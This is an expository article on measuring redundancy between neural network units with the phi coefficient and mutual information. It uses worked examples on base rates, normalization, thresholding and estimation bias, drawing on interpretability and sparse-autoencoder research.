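# Correlation and Mutual Information as Tests of Redundancy in Neural Representations

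## Units, binary attributes and the meanings of redundancy

An artificial neural network converts an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers before it produces an output. These lists are the network's internal representations, and each position in a list is a unit. To study how a network works, researchers often compare its units two at a time. They run the network on many inputs, record how strongly each unit responds, and calculate how closely the two sets of responses are related, usually with correlation or mutual information. They may take a high result as a sign that one unit duplicates the other and that the network could work without it, and a low result as a sign that each unit represents something different.

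Neither conclusion follows from the measurement alone. A high correlation can come from the photographs rather than the network, and two statistically independent units may both be impossible to describe. Different authors also use the word "redundant" for different properties.

### From a unit to a yes-or-no attribute

A unit's activation is its value for one input. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) call a unit a "neuron", meaning one coordinate of the vector that a language model computes for a word. They count 13 layers of 768 units each in BERT-base, an early language model, for a total of 9,984 units. In an image network, a unit is often a channel, which applies one filter at every position of the image, so its activation is a small map of numbers.

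Thresholding turns a unit into a binary attribute. The researcher picks a cut-off and counts the unit as "on" for every input where its activation exceeds the cut-off. The attribute's base rate is the fraction of inputs for which it is on.

Researchers put the cut-off in very different places. *Dynamical Phases and Resonance Phenomena in Information-Processing Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) sets each unit's cut-off at its mean, so a unit with a symmetric spread of values is on about half the time. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) sets the cut-off so high that a channel is on at only 0.5% of image positions. The same unit would yield quite different attributes under these two rules.

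Human annotations can be binary attributes too. A concept label records whether a named property, such as "wings", is present in an input.

Studies often analyze units in pairs, partly because larger groups have too many possible patterns to measure reliably with limited data. Twenty binary units have over a million possible on-off patterns, but they form only 190 pairs, each with four patterns. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) simulates the problem with 1,000 samples of artificial binary data. The estimated variety of patterns starts to fall below the true value at about eight variables, and then stops growing as more variables are added.

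### A hundred photographs

Suppose an annotator has gone through 100 photographs and marked whether each one shows wings, a beak and water. The counts for wings and beaks are these:

| | Beak | No beak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No wings | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The 45 photographs with both wings and a beak show birds. The five with wings but no beak show aeroplanes, and the five with a beak but no wings are close-ups of a bird's head. Water appears in a fifth of the photographs in each of the four groups, 20 in all, so it is statistically independent of wings and beaks in this collection.

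Entropy measures the uncertainty about an attribute before anyone looks at it. The wings label is on for half of the photographs, so it is as uncertain as a fair coin flip and its entropy is 1 bit. The water label is on for only one photograph in five, so it is easier to guess and its entropy is 0.72 bits.

Correlation measures how consistently two attributes go together, on a scale from −1 (they always disagree) through 0 (no tendency either way) to 1 (they always agree). For binary attributes, it is also called the phi coefficient. Wings and beak have a correlation of 0.8.

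Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one attribute reduces the uncertainty about the other. Someone who knows whether a photograph shows a beak can correctly guess whether it shows wings nine times out of ten. That leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information of wings and beak is 0.53 bits. The mutual information of wings and water is zero.

Correlation and mutual information are not interchangeable scales. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either attribute, and an attribute that is on 0.5% of the time has an entropy below 0.05 bits. Two perfect copies of such an attribute therefore have a correlation of 1 but mutual information that looks negligible.

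### Units with units, units with labels, labels with labels

Researchers can apply either measure to two units, to a unit and a concept label, or to two concept labels. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, so it is easy to confuse one comparison with another.

Comparing two units with each other shows whether they respond to the same inputs, and it requires no human annotation. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (2022), for instance, computes the mutual information between every pair of neurons in a network as an indicator of how diverse the neurons are. The two units can also belong to different networks. *Convergent Learning* (2015) uses correlation and mutual information to match neurons across networks.

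Comparing a unit with a concept label shows whether the unit's responses match something a person can name. Bau and colleagues do this for image networks. They treat each thresholded channel as a prediction of where a concept appears in the image and score it by its overlap with the region that human annotators marked.

Comparing two labels with each other shows which properties occur together in the chosen inputs, regardless of the network, and people tend to skip this comparison. Imagine a network with one unit that is on exactly when a photograph shows wings and another that is on exactly when it shows a beak. The units have a correlation of 0.8, so a researcher who looked only at them might call them near-duplicates. But the labels also have a correlation of 0.8. The units accurately detect different things, and their correlation comes entirely from the many birds in the collection. Adding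 photographs of aeroplanes, which have wings but no beaks, would lower the correlation without any change to the network.

### What "redundant" can mean

In one sense, a unit is redundant if another unit gives nearly the same signal, so that one predicts the other. Dalvi and colleagues use this sense when they group neurons with strongly correlated activations, and it is the sense that pairwise measures fit best. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, define redundancy more broadly, counting a unit as redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in its layer. Such a unit need not closely resemble any one of the others.

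A different sense of redundancy depends on a target outside the units, such as whether the photograph shows a bird. Two units have task-relative redundancy if they carry some of the same information about that target. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, formally defined this redundancy as the smallest amount of information that any source provides about each value of the target, averaged over those values. A wing unit and a beak unit are both informative about birds, so they are redundant for that target even though they disagree on ten photographs. Two identical units that respond to grainy film have no redundancy about birds if graininess is unrelated to whether a photograph shows a bird. Neuroscientists make the same distinction. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic*, a study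 of brain recordings, contrasts the redundancy it examines, which concerns a stimulus that the experimenters control, with work on how activity varies together across brain regions at rest.

Engineers who want smaller networks instead call a unit redundant if they can remove it without loss. The direct test is to remove the unit and measure the change in output or performance. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) traces the use of this test on groups of units to work by Sietsma and Dow in 1988, and notes that the number of combinations soon makes it computationally demanding.

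Casper and colleagues construct networks in which a duplicate unit is not removable. In a simple example similar to theirs, two units are identical, and the next layer computes 51 times the first minus 50 times the second. With both present, the result equals their common value. Removing the second makes the result 51 times as large. Conversely, a unit unlike every other unit in its layer can still be removable if the next layer gives it a weight of zero.

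Some definitions of redundancy combine these properties. *What Matters In The Structured Pruning of Generative Language Models?* (2023) counts a neuron as redundant if it has almost no influence on the result, or if a weighted sum of other neurons reproduces it. The paper notes that two copies can both strongly affect the output. Dalvi and colleagues also count neurons as redundant if they are merely irrelevant to a task. This is reasonable when the goal is to shrink a network, but readers cannot treat a figure for "redundant neurons" as a count of duplicates.

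### Entangled units and meaningful units

A unit is entangled if its value depends on more than one concept. Suppose a unit is on whenever a photograph shows wings, water or both, as 60 of the 100 do. Its correlation with the wings label is 0.82, slightly higher than the correlation between wings and beak. A researcher who compared the unit only with the wings label would probably classify it as a wing detector. Its correlation of 0.41 with the water label shows that it also depends on water, but a researcher can calculate that correlation only if the photographs are labeled for water.

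This definition requires dependence, so correlation alone is not enough. The accurate wing detector also correlates with the beak label, but it does not depend on beaks, because it responds to an aeroplane and not to a close-up of a bird's head.

A unit is meaningful here if labels or other evidence besides activation statistics show that its responses match a concept a person can name. Activations alone cannot show this. Two perfect wing detectors are both meaningful even though they are completely redundant, while two units that each respond to an arbitrary set of photographs may have a correlation of zero without matching any such concept.

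Bau and colleagues separated the two properties experimentally in a real network. They rotated the representation in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, replacing its 256 channels with random mixtures of those channels. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and leave the network's outputs unchanged. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. A rotation also preserves the number of linearly independent units, so the number of redundant units under Casper and colleagues' weighted-sum definition would have stayed the same. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability is a distinct quality that researchers have to measure separately.

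It is open to dispute how much a match between a unit and a label proves. Bau and colleagues accepted a match when the overlap between unit and concept exceeded 4%, a low threshold. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units exceed it, even in the network with the best results. More fundamentally, it objects that a match does not show that the network uses the unit for that concept. Testing this requires removing the unit and checking whether the network performs worse on that concept.

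### Barlow's hypothesis

Interest in redundancy among units predates modern neural networks and owes much to Horace Barlow, a Cambridge physiologist who wanted to know what the relay stations between the sense organs and the brain are for. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), he proposed that they recode sensory messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. He took the term from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, where redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. A newspaper does something similar when it doesn't report that the sun set last night, because readers already assume it did.

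To make the idea exact, Barlow treated nerve signals as binary, so that in a short interval a fibre either carries an impulse or does not. He considered a relay with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. There are 24 ways to assign the four input patterns to the four output patterns without losing information. The assignment that uses the fewest impulses on average gives the most common input pattern no impulses and the rarest two. If A and B are both infrequent, and B almost never occurs without A, this assignment makes one of the output fibres active exactly when A and B differ. Barlow remarked that nobody could adequately describe such a fibre by its responses to either input alone.

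In the photograph example, we can keep the wings label and replace the beak label with a new attribute that is on when a photograph has wings or a beak but not both. The new pair determines the old pair, so no information is lost. The new attribute is on for 5 of the 50 photographs with wings and 5 of the 50 without, so its mutual information with wings is zero, whereas the wings and beak labels shared 0.53 bits. Removing this redundancy has replaced a meaningful attribute with an obscure one, because the new attribute groups aeroplanes with close-ups of birds' heads, and no ordinary word describes that group.

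Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) took back part of the hypothesis, saying he had been wrong to stress compression and the use of few neurons. One reason was that the two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres from the retina, while the first visual area of the cortex alone has about a billion neurons. Capacity therefore probably grows between the retina and the cortex, and since the brain cannot create information about the stimulus, redundancy must grow with it.

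Barlow's other reason concerned learning. An animal has to estimate how often things happen, but in a compressed code each neuron is active for many different things, so no single neuron's activity gives an accurate count of any one of them. In the simpler of two models he cites, ten binary elements are enough to tell 1,000 states apart, but reliably counting how often each one occurs takes roughly 1,000 elements.

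Barlow still held that brains must discover the statistical structure of their input. He also granted that using one word for so many forms of redundancy may mislead, and he distinguished two of them. Manifest redundancy comes from unequal base rates. The water label, for example, leaves 28% of its one-bit capacity unused because water is uncommon. Hidden redundancy lies in how elements occur together, as wings and beaks do. Barlow now thought that a good code should turn hidden redundancy into manifest redundancy, using many elements that are independent of one another and rarely active. Sparse autoencoders, now used to decompose network representations, also rely on rarely active units.

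Machine learning had by then taken up the earlier version. Ver Steeg (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation*, traces the idea from a 1989 paper by Barlow and two colleagues, which argued that neurons in a compressed representation should fire independently because correlations signal redundancy. Redlich (1993), in *Redundancy Reduction as a Strategy for Unsupervised Learning*, made the principle a strategy for learning without labels. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, re-describes the data in components that depend on one another as little as possible. Educative's *Barlow Twins* explains a later training method for image networks that is named after Barlow. Ver Steeg cautions that there is no reason to expect the intermediate steps a method may take toward independent components to be meaningful, because the objective places no requirement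 on them.

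## Correlation and mutual information for two binary attributes

The correlation of 0.8 and the 0.53 bits for wings and beaks both come from the same four counts. Dividing those counts by the number of photographs gives a table of joint frequencies. For any two binary attributes A and B, let p and q be their base rates, and let r be the fraction of inputs on which both are on. These three numbers fill the whole table:

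| | B on | B off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on | r | p − r | p |
| A off | q − r | 1 − p − q + r | 1 − p |
| Total | q | 1 − q | 1 |

If A and B were independent, each cell would equal its row total times its column total, so r would equal pq. The difference D = r − pq is the covariance. Because the row and column totals are fixed, the two cells where the attributes agree exceed their independent values by D, and the two where they disagree fall short by D. For wings and beaks, r is 0.45 and pq is 0.25, so D is 0.20.

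The phi coefficient is the covariance over the product of the two standard deviations. A binary attribute with base rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

φ = (r − pq) / √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q)).

For wings and beaks this is 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.8.

Mutual information compares each cell with its independent value by ratio instead of by difference. It is the average logarithm of that ratio, with each cell weighted by its own frequency:

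I = Σ cell × log₂(cell / (row total × column total)).

An empty cell adds nothing to the mutual information. For wings and beaks, the two agreeing cells each add 0.45 × log₂(1.8), or about 0.38 bits, and the two disagreeing cells each subtract about 0.12 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. The total is never negative, even when some of its terms are.

### Why zero correlation means independence

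Two binary attributes are independent exactly when they are uncorrelated, which is not true of variables in general. If φ is zero, then D is zero and r = pq. The cell for A without B is then p − pq, which equals p(1 − q), and the other two cells work out the same way. Every cell therefore equals the product of its totals, which is the definition of independence. Conversely, independence requires r = pq, which makes φ zero. *Estimating the Joint Distribution of Two Binary Variables with Marginal Statistics* (2025) notes the same property when it introduces phi.

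Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. For binary attributes, then, it reveals no dependence that phi misses.

With p and q held constant, mutual information rises as D moves away from zero in either direction. Its slope against D is the logarithm of the product of the two agreeing cells divided by the product of the two disagreeing cells, and this logarithm has the same sign as D. Phi and mutual information therefore give the same ranking among positively correlated pairs with the same base rates. However, mutual information does not distinguish positive from negative correlation. A wing unit and a unit that is on for every photograph without wings share 1 bit, as do two identical wing units, but phi is −1 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

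The proof works because r is the only free number once the base rates are known. Activations with more than two values can be uncorrelated and still share information. Suppose one unit's activation is −1, 0 or 1, each on a third of the inputs, and another unit's activation is the square of the first. Their correlation is zero, because the squared activation is equally high at both ends of the range. Yet the first activation determines the second, and their mutual information is 0.92 bits. A continuous activation spread evenly between −1 and 1 also has zero correlation with its absolute value.

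Thresholding can destroy this kind of dependence. If the continuous unit counts as on above 0 and its absolute value counts as on above 0.5, each attribute is on for half of the inputs and both are on for a quarter. They are therefore independent, and mutual information is now zero too. Raising the first cut-off to 0.5 would bring phi to 0.58. Anyone using mutual information to detect curved relationships has to calculate it before thresholding. Even then, using it instead of correlation may make little difference. In *Convergent Learning*, both measures gave similar matches between neurons of convolutional networks.

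### Weak dependence: half of phi squared

When dependence is weak, each measure approximately determines the other, apart from the sign. Let e be a cell's independent value, and write the actual cell as e(1 + δ), where δ is D/e in the agreeing cells and −D/e in the others. With natural logarithms, which give mutual information in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits),

I = Σ e(1 + δ) ln(1 + δ) ≈ Σ e(δ + δ²/2).

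The approximation replaces ln(1 + δ) with δ − δ²/2 and drops the cubes. The eδ terms are D, −D, −D and D, so they cancel. That leaves half of D² times the sum of 1/e over the four cells, and this sum equals 1 / (p(1 − p) q(1 − q)). Therefore

I ≈ φ²/2 nats, or about 0.72 φ² bits.

Marinescu (2026), in *Mutual Information second order expansion is the Pearson's chi-square statistic*, shows that for tables of any size, the second-order term of mutual information is, up to a scale factor, the statistic in Pearson's chi-square test of independence. For a two-by-two table, that statistic is φ² times the number of inputs. *On Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference* (2019) reaches a similar result by splitting the dependence between two variables into modes, each with its own correlation. Under weak dependence, each mode adds half of its squared correlation to the mutual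 information, and two binary attributes have only one mode.

*Inference algorithms for gene networks* (2008) works out what this approximation implies for reconstructing a network from weakly correlated binary variables. Replacing correlations with mutual information adds nothing in this case, because the two carry the same information.

"Weak" must mean that δ is small in every cell, which a small phi does not guarantee. The remainder in Marinescu's expansion contains inverse powers of the cell probabilities, so it can be large when some cells are rare. For two balanced attributes that agree on two-thirds of inputs, phi is 0.33 and the approximation gives 0.080 bits, close to the true 0.082. The examples below show that the approximation can be badly wrong for rare attributes.

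### How base rates limit phi

Two attributes cannot be on together more often than the rarer one is on. They also cannot be on together less often than p + q − 1, since otherwise the total would exceed the number of inputs. So r lies between the larger of 0 and p + q − 1 and the smaller of p and q. Putting these limits into the formula, with A as the rarer attribute, gives

largest φ = √( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ).

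If p + q is at most 1, as it is for any two rare attributes,

smallest φ = −√( pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q)) ).

If p + q is more than 1, the fraction under the root is the other way up.

| Base rates | Smallest phi | Largest phi |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | −0.11 | 1 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 0.01 and 0.1 | −0.03 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 and 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

Phi can reach 1 only if the base rates are equal, and −1 only if they add up to 1. Phi can cover its full range only when both attributes are on half the time.

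Papers in several fields have pointed out that base rates limit the range of the correlation. *Network Constraints on the Mixing Patterns of Binary Node Metadata* (Cinelli, Peel and colleagues, 2019), a study of whether similar people link to each other in social networks, describes this limit as known but often overlooked. *Windfalls and pitfalls* (Edge, Gorroochurn and Rosenberg, 2013) lists it among common misunderstandings in genetics, where researchers correlate the presence of two gene variants. In its example, one pair of variants has a squared correlation of 1/40 and another has 1/4. The first pair looks far more weakly related, but its base rates allow at most 1/25, so it reaches 62.5% of its maximum, while the second pair reaches only 50%.

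Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, conclude that phi is not a suitable measure of dependence. Their opening example is the Leicester smallpox epidemic of 1892–93, in which 197 of 199 vaccinated patients recovered, compared with 139 of 158 unvaccinated patients. Phi is only 0.23 here. They recommend, among others, Cole's coefficient, which for a positive correlation is phi divided by the largest value it could have given how common each attribute is. For Leicester it is 0.83, though with a 90% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.96.

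When the correlation is positive, Cole's coefficient equals (P(B|A) − q) / (1 − q), where A is the rarer attribute, q is the base rate of B, and P(B|A) is the fraction of inputs with A on for which B is also on. It measures how far the frequency of B rises above its base rate when A is on, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Recovery was 94.1% overall and 99.0% among the vaccinated, so the coefficient is 4.9 / 5.9, or 0.83.

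Pohle and colleagues find phi useful as a measure of how close two attributes are to being equal, since it is 1 only when they are on for exactly the same inputs. They count this against it as a measure of dependence, because they want to take the base rates as given. Someone looking for duplicate units has no reason to take the base rates as given. Two units that are on for very different fractions of the inputs are not duplicates, however strongly they depend on each other, so phi should be low for them.

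### Dogs, animals and duplicates

Worked examples with rare attributes are useful because the latents of sparse autoencoders are rarely on. Suppose that 10% of the photographs in a large collection show an animal and 1% show a dog. Every dog is an animal, so r is 0.01 and D is 0.01 − 0.001, or 0.009. Phi is 0.30, the largest value these base rates allow. The mutual information is 0.034 bits.

Suppose that another 1% of the photographs show a horse and none shows both a dog and a horse. If the two attributes were independent, they would occur together in one photograph in 10,000, so r is only 0.0001 lower when they never do. Phi is −0.01, again the limit for these base rates, and the mutual information is 0.00015 bits. By either measure the pair is almost indistinguishable from an independent one, even though each attribute rules out the other. The difference is also hard to detect by counting,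 because more than a third of samples of 10,000 photographs would contain none with both attributes even if the attributes were independent.

Two units that are both on for exactly the dog photographs, which make up 1% of the inputs, have a phi of 1 but share only 0.081 bits. Two balanced attributes that agree on two-thirds of inputs share 0.082 bits, so ranking pairs by mutual information would put them just above the duplicate units. A researcher who kept only pairs with more than 0.1 bits would miss every pair of duplicates with a base rate below about 1.3%.

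The small value is correct because mutual information is an average over all inputs, and for 99% of them both units are off, which is easy to predict. Mutual information is suitable for measuring how much information two attributes share per input, but not for finding duplicates among units with different base rates.

The approximation from phi fails for all three rare pairs. It gives 0.066 bits for dogs and animals, about twice the true value, and 0.00007 bits for dogs and horses, about half the true value. For the duplicates it gives 0.72 bits, nine times the true value. The probability that both duplicates are on is a hundred times what it would be under independence, so δ is far from small.

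### Choosing a scale

Researchers often rescale these measures so that they can compare pairs with different base rates. The rescaled values disagree most about dogs and animals:

| | Dog and animal | Dog and horse | Duplicates | Balanced, two-thirds agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 0.01, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Phi | 0.30 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.034 | 0.00015 | 0.081 | 0.082 |
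| Mutual information / smaller entropy | 0.42 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Mutual information / geometric mean of entropies | 0.17 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Phi / its limit (Cole's coefficient) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Cole's coefficient is a good test of whether one attribute lies inside another, or whether two attributes exclude each other. It can't separate duplicates from nested pairs, since both score 1. When the correlation is negative, the coefficient divides phi by the magnitude of its most negative possible value, which makes it fragile for rare attributes. For example, dogs and horses score −1 because they never appear together, though chance alone would put both in only one of every 10,000 photographs.

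Mutual information is usually divided by a quantity it cannot exceed. *Normalized Mutual Information to evaluate overlapping community finding algorithms* (2011) lists five such divisors, in increasing order: the smaller entropy, the geometric mean of the two entropies, their arithmetic mean, the larger entropy, and the joint entropy. These divisors come largely from work on comparing groupings of the same objects, and not all the arguments for them apply to binary attributes.

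*Structure and inference in annotated networks* (2015) divides mutual information by the smaller of the two entropies, so that the result is 1 whenever one grouping perfectly predicts the other. For example, a person's city determines their country, but not the reverse, so dividing by the smaller entropy gives 1 and dividing by anything larger gives less.

This cannot happen with two binary attributes. If one completely determines the other, and neither is constant, they must be identical or exact opposites, so their entropies are equal and all five divisors are the same. Every dog is an animal, but a photograph without a dog may or may not show an animal, so dividing by the smaller entropy gives 0.42 for dogs and animals rather than 1.

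*Accurate estimation of the normalized mutual information of multidimensional data* (2024) justifies the geometric mean by analogy with correlation. The mutual information of a variable with itself is its entropy, much as the covariance of a variable with itself is its variance. Dividing by the geometric mean of the entropies thus resembles dividing a covariance by two standard deviations. Like phi, this normalization penalizes unequal base rates, so dogs and animals score only 0.17. It is a reasonable choice for finding duplicates if the sign of the correlation does not matter, although for binary attributes phi works as well, takes less arithmetic and keeps the sign.

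Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, object to every symmetric divisor when one of the two variables is a fixed standard, such as a concept label. Such a divisor varies with the candidate, which can change which candidate scores highest. Suppose a researcher wants the unit most informative about dogs. One candidate is on for every animal. The other is on for a tenth of the dog photographs and nothing else, so its base rate is 0.001. Dividing by the smaller entropy gives the narrow unit 0.59 and the animal unit 0.42, and dividing by the geometric mean gives them 0.22 and 0.17. But the narrow unit removes only 8% of the uncertainty about dogs, while the animal unit removes 42%. Jerdee and colleagues recommend dividing by the entropy of the standard alone, which gives these percentages and so ranks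 the candidates by the information they provide.

The Jaccard overlap is the fraction of inputs with at least one attribute on for which both are on, or r / (p + q − r). *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), a study of sparse autoencoder latents, uses it alongside phi and several other measures of co-occurrence. One of these, simple matching, is the fraction of inputs on which two attributes agree, which can be high for rare attributes even if they seldom occur together. For example, the attributes for dogs and horses agree on 98% of photographs because most photographs contain neither animal. The Jaccard overlap excludes those photographs and is zero for this pair.

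The overlap is not corrected for chance. Two independent attributes have an overlap of 0.33 if both base rates are 0.5, but 0.005 if both are 0.01, so the measure is best for comparing attributes that are all rare. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes latents as potentially redundant if their overlap with the closest "sibling" in a hierarchy exceeds 0.5. About 1,700 latents met this condition in a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Two latents with equal base rates meet it if each is on for more than two-thirds of the other's inputs. Nesting can also produce an overlap above 0.5. If one latent is on for 60% of another's inputs and for no others, their overlap is 0.6, but the narrower latent may represent a real subcategory.

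### Implications that run one way

A dog is always an animal, but an animal is usually not a dog. Phi, mutual information and the Jaccard overlap cannot express this, because their values stay the same if the two attributes change places. For phi, the reason is visible in another form of its formula:

φ² = [P(B|A) − P(B|not A)] × [P(A|B) − P(A|not B)].

Each bracket is the difference that one attribute makes to the frequency of the other. The presence of a dog raises the frequency of animals by 0.91, from 0.09 to 1, but the presence of an animal raises the frequency of dogs by only 0.10. Multiplying these differences combines a strong dependence and a weak one into a middling value. Two attributes also have a phi of 0.30 if each has a base rate of 0.10 and is present in 37% of the inputs that have the other, although neither implies the other.

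Reporting the two conditional probabilities separately solves the problem, and they take one division each:

| | P(B\|A) = r/p | P(A\|B) = r/q |
|---|---|---|
| A = dog, B = animal | 1 | 0.10 |
| A = dog, B = horse | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced, two-thirds agreement | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A and B are likely duplicates if P(A|B) and P(B|A) are both near 1. When only P(B|A) is near 1 and P(A|B) is well below it, nearly all inputs with A also have B, but many inputs with B lack A. Interpreting these values also requires the base rates, because if B is on for 95% of all inputs, P(B|A) is 0.95 for any attribute A that is independent of B.

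Nested and exclusive attributes occur in real networks. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) groups latents into families in which the "child" latents all occur with a "parent" latent but rarely with one another. A search for high phi alone could miss the link between a rare child and a common parent, and would treat two children of the same parent as unrelated. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* tries conditional co-activation as one way to build hierarchies, but for one type of sparse autoencoder the conditional values were too low to produce one.

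Dividing mutual information by each attribute's entropy in turn also gives two different values, but they do not show which attribute implies the other. Knowing whether a photograph shows an animal removes 42% of the uncertainty about whether it shows a dog, while knowing whether it shows a dog removes only 7% of the uncertainty about whether it shows an animal. The animal attribute has the larger share even though a dog implies an animal. This is because most photographs show no animal, which rules out a dog, while only one in a hundred shows a dog, which guarantees an animal.

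## Turning activations into a table of pairs

The formulas for phi and mutual information use base rates and a joint frequency, which a researcher has to estimate for a real network. The researcher chooses inputs, records activations, sets a cut-off for each unit, counts how often each pair is on together, allows for sampling error and ranks the pairs. A poor choice at any of these steps can put the wrong pairs at the top of the ranking.

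### Inputs and recordings

Suppose that two units of a language model are each on for half of all computer code and 1% of all prose, and that they are independent within each type of text. Phi is then zero when calculated separately for code and for prose. In a mixed sample that is one-tenth code, it is 0.39, because a text that turns one unit on is probably code, and code often turns on the other. A hundred such units would produce 4,950 pairs with this correlation. A larger sample of the same mixture would only estimate the 0.39 more precisely.

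Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every unit has an activation at every token. The researcher has to decide whether to include the padding that brings short texts up to a common length, the special tokens that mark where a text begins, and the first token of each text. Leaving out just one token per text can greatly change the results, as the massive activations described below show. In an image network, the researcher has to decide whether to count every position in a channel's map, as Bau and colleagues do, or only the highest activation in each image.

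### Where to cut

The simplest cut-off is zero. It suits sparse autoencoder latents, which are exactly zero on most inputs, but works less well for other units. If a unit's activations spread evenly around zero, the unit counts as on for half of the inputs, and a faint response counts as much as a strong one. Base rates also differ between units, which limits how high phi can go.

A quantile cut-off fixes the base rate instead, for example by counting each unit as on for its highest 1% of activations. Phi can then reach 1 for any pair, but the base rate no longer depends on the unit. If a unit detects something that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, 99% of the inputs counted as on will not contain it.

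Thresholding can hide much of a strong relationship. For example, if two units' activations follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, thresholding both at the median gives a phi of 0.59, and thresholding both at the top 1% gives 0.37. If one is thresholded at the median and the other at the top 1%, phi cannot exceed 0.10. A rule such as "phi above 0.5 means duplicate" therefore means different things depending on the thresholds, so the researcher has to report them.

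A fixed cut cannot make the attributes of independent units dependent, because each attribute depends only on its own unit. It can make the attributes correlated when the units are dependent but uncorrelated, like an activation and its absolute value. A cut that depends on other units can create dependence between the attributes of independent units. For example, if only the strongest of four similar units counts as on for each input, one unit being on means the other three are off, and every pair has a phi of −0.33. Many sparse autoencoders have a rule like this built in, but they keep dozens of latents out of thousands, so its direct effect on any one pair is tiny.

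Using several bins preserves more of the activation's range. *Weakly Supervised Recovery of Semantic Attributes* (Ali, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues, 2021) divides each unit's range into 2^b equal-width bins, where b is the number of bits per unit. Each bin has two attributes, one that is on when the activation falls inside the bin and one that is on when it falls outside. With n units, this gives 2^(b+1) × n attributes. The paper's purpose was to match units with human labels, not to look for duplicates.

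With one bit there are two bins, so each unit yields four attributes: "low", "high", "not low" and "not high". But "high" and "not low" are the same attribute, and so are "low" and "not high". In one of the settings that Ali and colleagues report, 512 units become 2,048 attributes, although there are still only 512 different yes-or-no properties. Within each unit, two pairs of attributes have a phi of 1 and four have a phi of −1, which makes 1,024 perfect duplicates and 2,048 exact opposites in total. Mutual information has the same value for a unit's duplicates and its opposites, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Each pair of different units appears 16 times, eight times with its own phi and eight with the sign reversed.

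A search for duplicates should therefore keep one attribute per one-bit unit. For units with more bits, it should skip pairs from the same unit, because an activation cannot be in two bins at once. If a unit has 16 equally full bins, any two of them have a phi of −0.07 and a Cole's coefficient of −1, the lowest possible value.

Equal-width bins are also sensitive to outliers. Ali and colleagues set the bins from the smallest and largest activations. If the smallest is zero, a one-bit cut falls at half of the largest. Suppose a unit's activations run from 0 to 10, and one more input produces 100. The cut moves from 5 to 50, and the unit is now on only for that input.

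*MCIR* (2026), which presents a method for explaining a model's predictions, treats any discretization of continuous values as a separate choice that researchers have to state and evaluate. For a table of pairs, a reasonable way to evaluate that choice is to repeat the analysis with two or three different cuts and see which pairs stay near the top.

### Counting and sampling error

A simple counting mistake can distort the base rates. Delisle and Tan (2026) disclose in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that their code counted how often each latent was on across 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000. This inflated every base rate by 6.5%, so their minimum base rate for including a latent was about 0.00094, not the intended 0.001.

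Putting the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information gives the plug-in estimate. For independent attributes, this estimate is too high on average. Their true mutual information is zero, but the estimate is positive unless the sample matches independence exactly, which it almost never does. Since I ≈ φ²/2, and phi calculated from N inputs varies around zero with a variance of about 1/N, the bias is about 1/(2N) nats, or 0.72/N bits.

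*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) gives the general formula for the first-order bias, which is (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2N) nats for variables with r and s possible values and N samples. For two binary attributes and 100 photographs, the bias is 0.007 bits, which is small compared with the 0.53 bits for wings and beaks. With 16 bins per unit and the same N, the bias is 225 times as large.

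The G-test, a standard test of independence, uses the same quantity. Its statistic is G = 2N × I, with I in nats. For two independent binary attributes and a large sample, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. This distribution has a mean of 1, which equals the bias of 1/(2N) multiplied by 2N. G exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of samples. Bâ checked this by drawing 2,000 samples of 50 inputs and 2,000 samples of 500 inputs from a table with a quarter of the inputs in each cell. The average G was 1.05 with 50 inputs and 1.00 with 500.

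Subtracting 1/(2N) is worthwhile when reporting how much information two attributes share. Bâ points out that it does not change the result of the test, because the critical value shifts by the same amount. It also does not change the ranking of binary pairs measured on the same inputs, because it lowers all their estimates equally.

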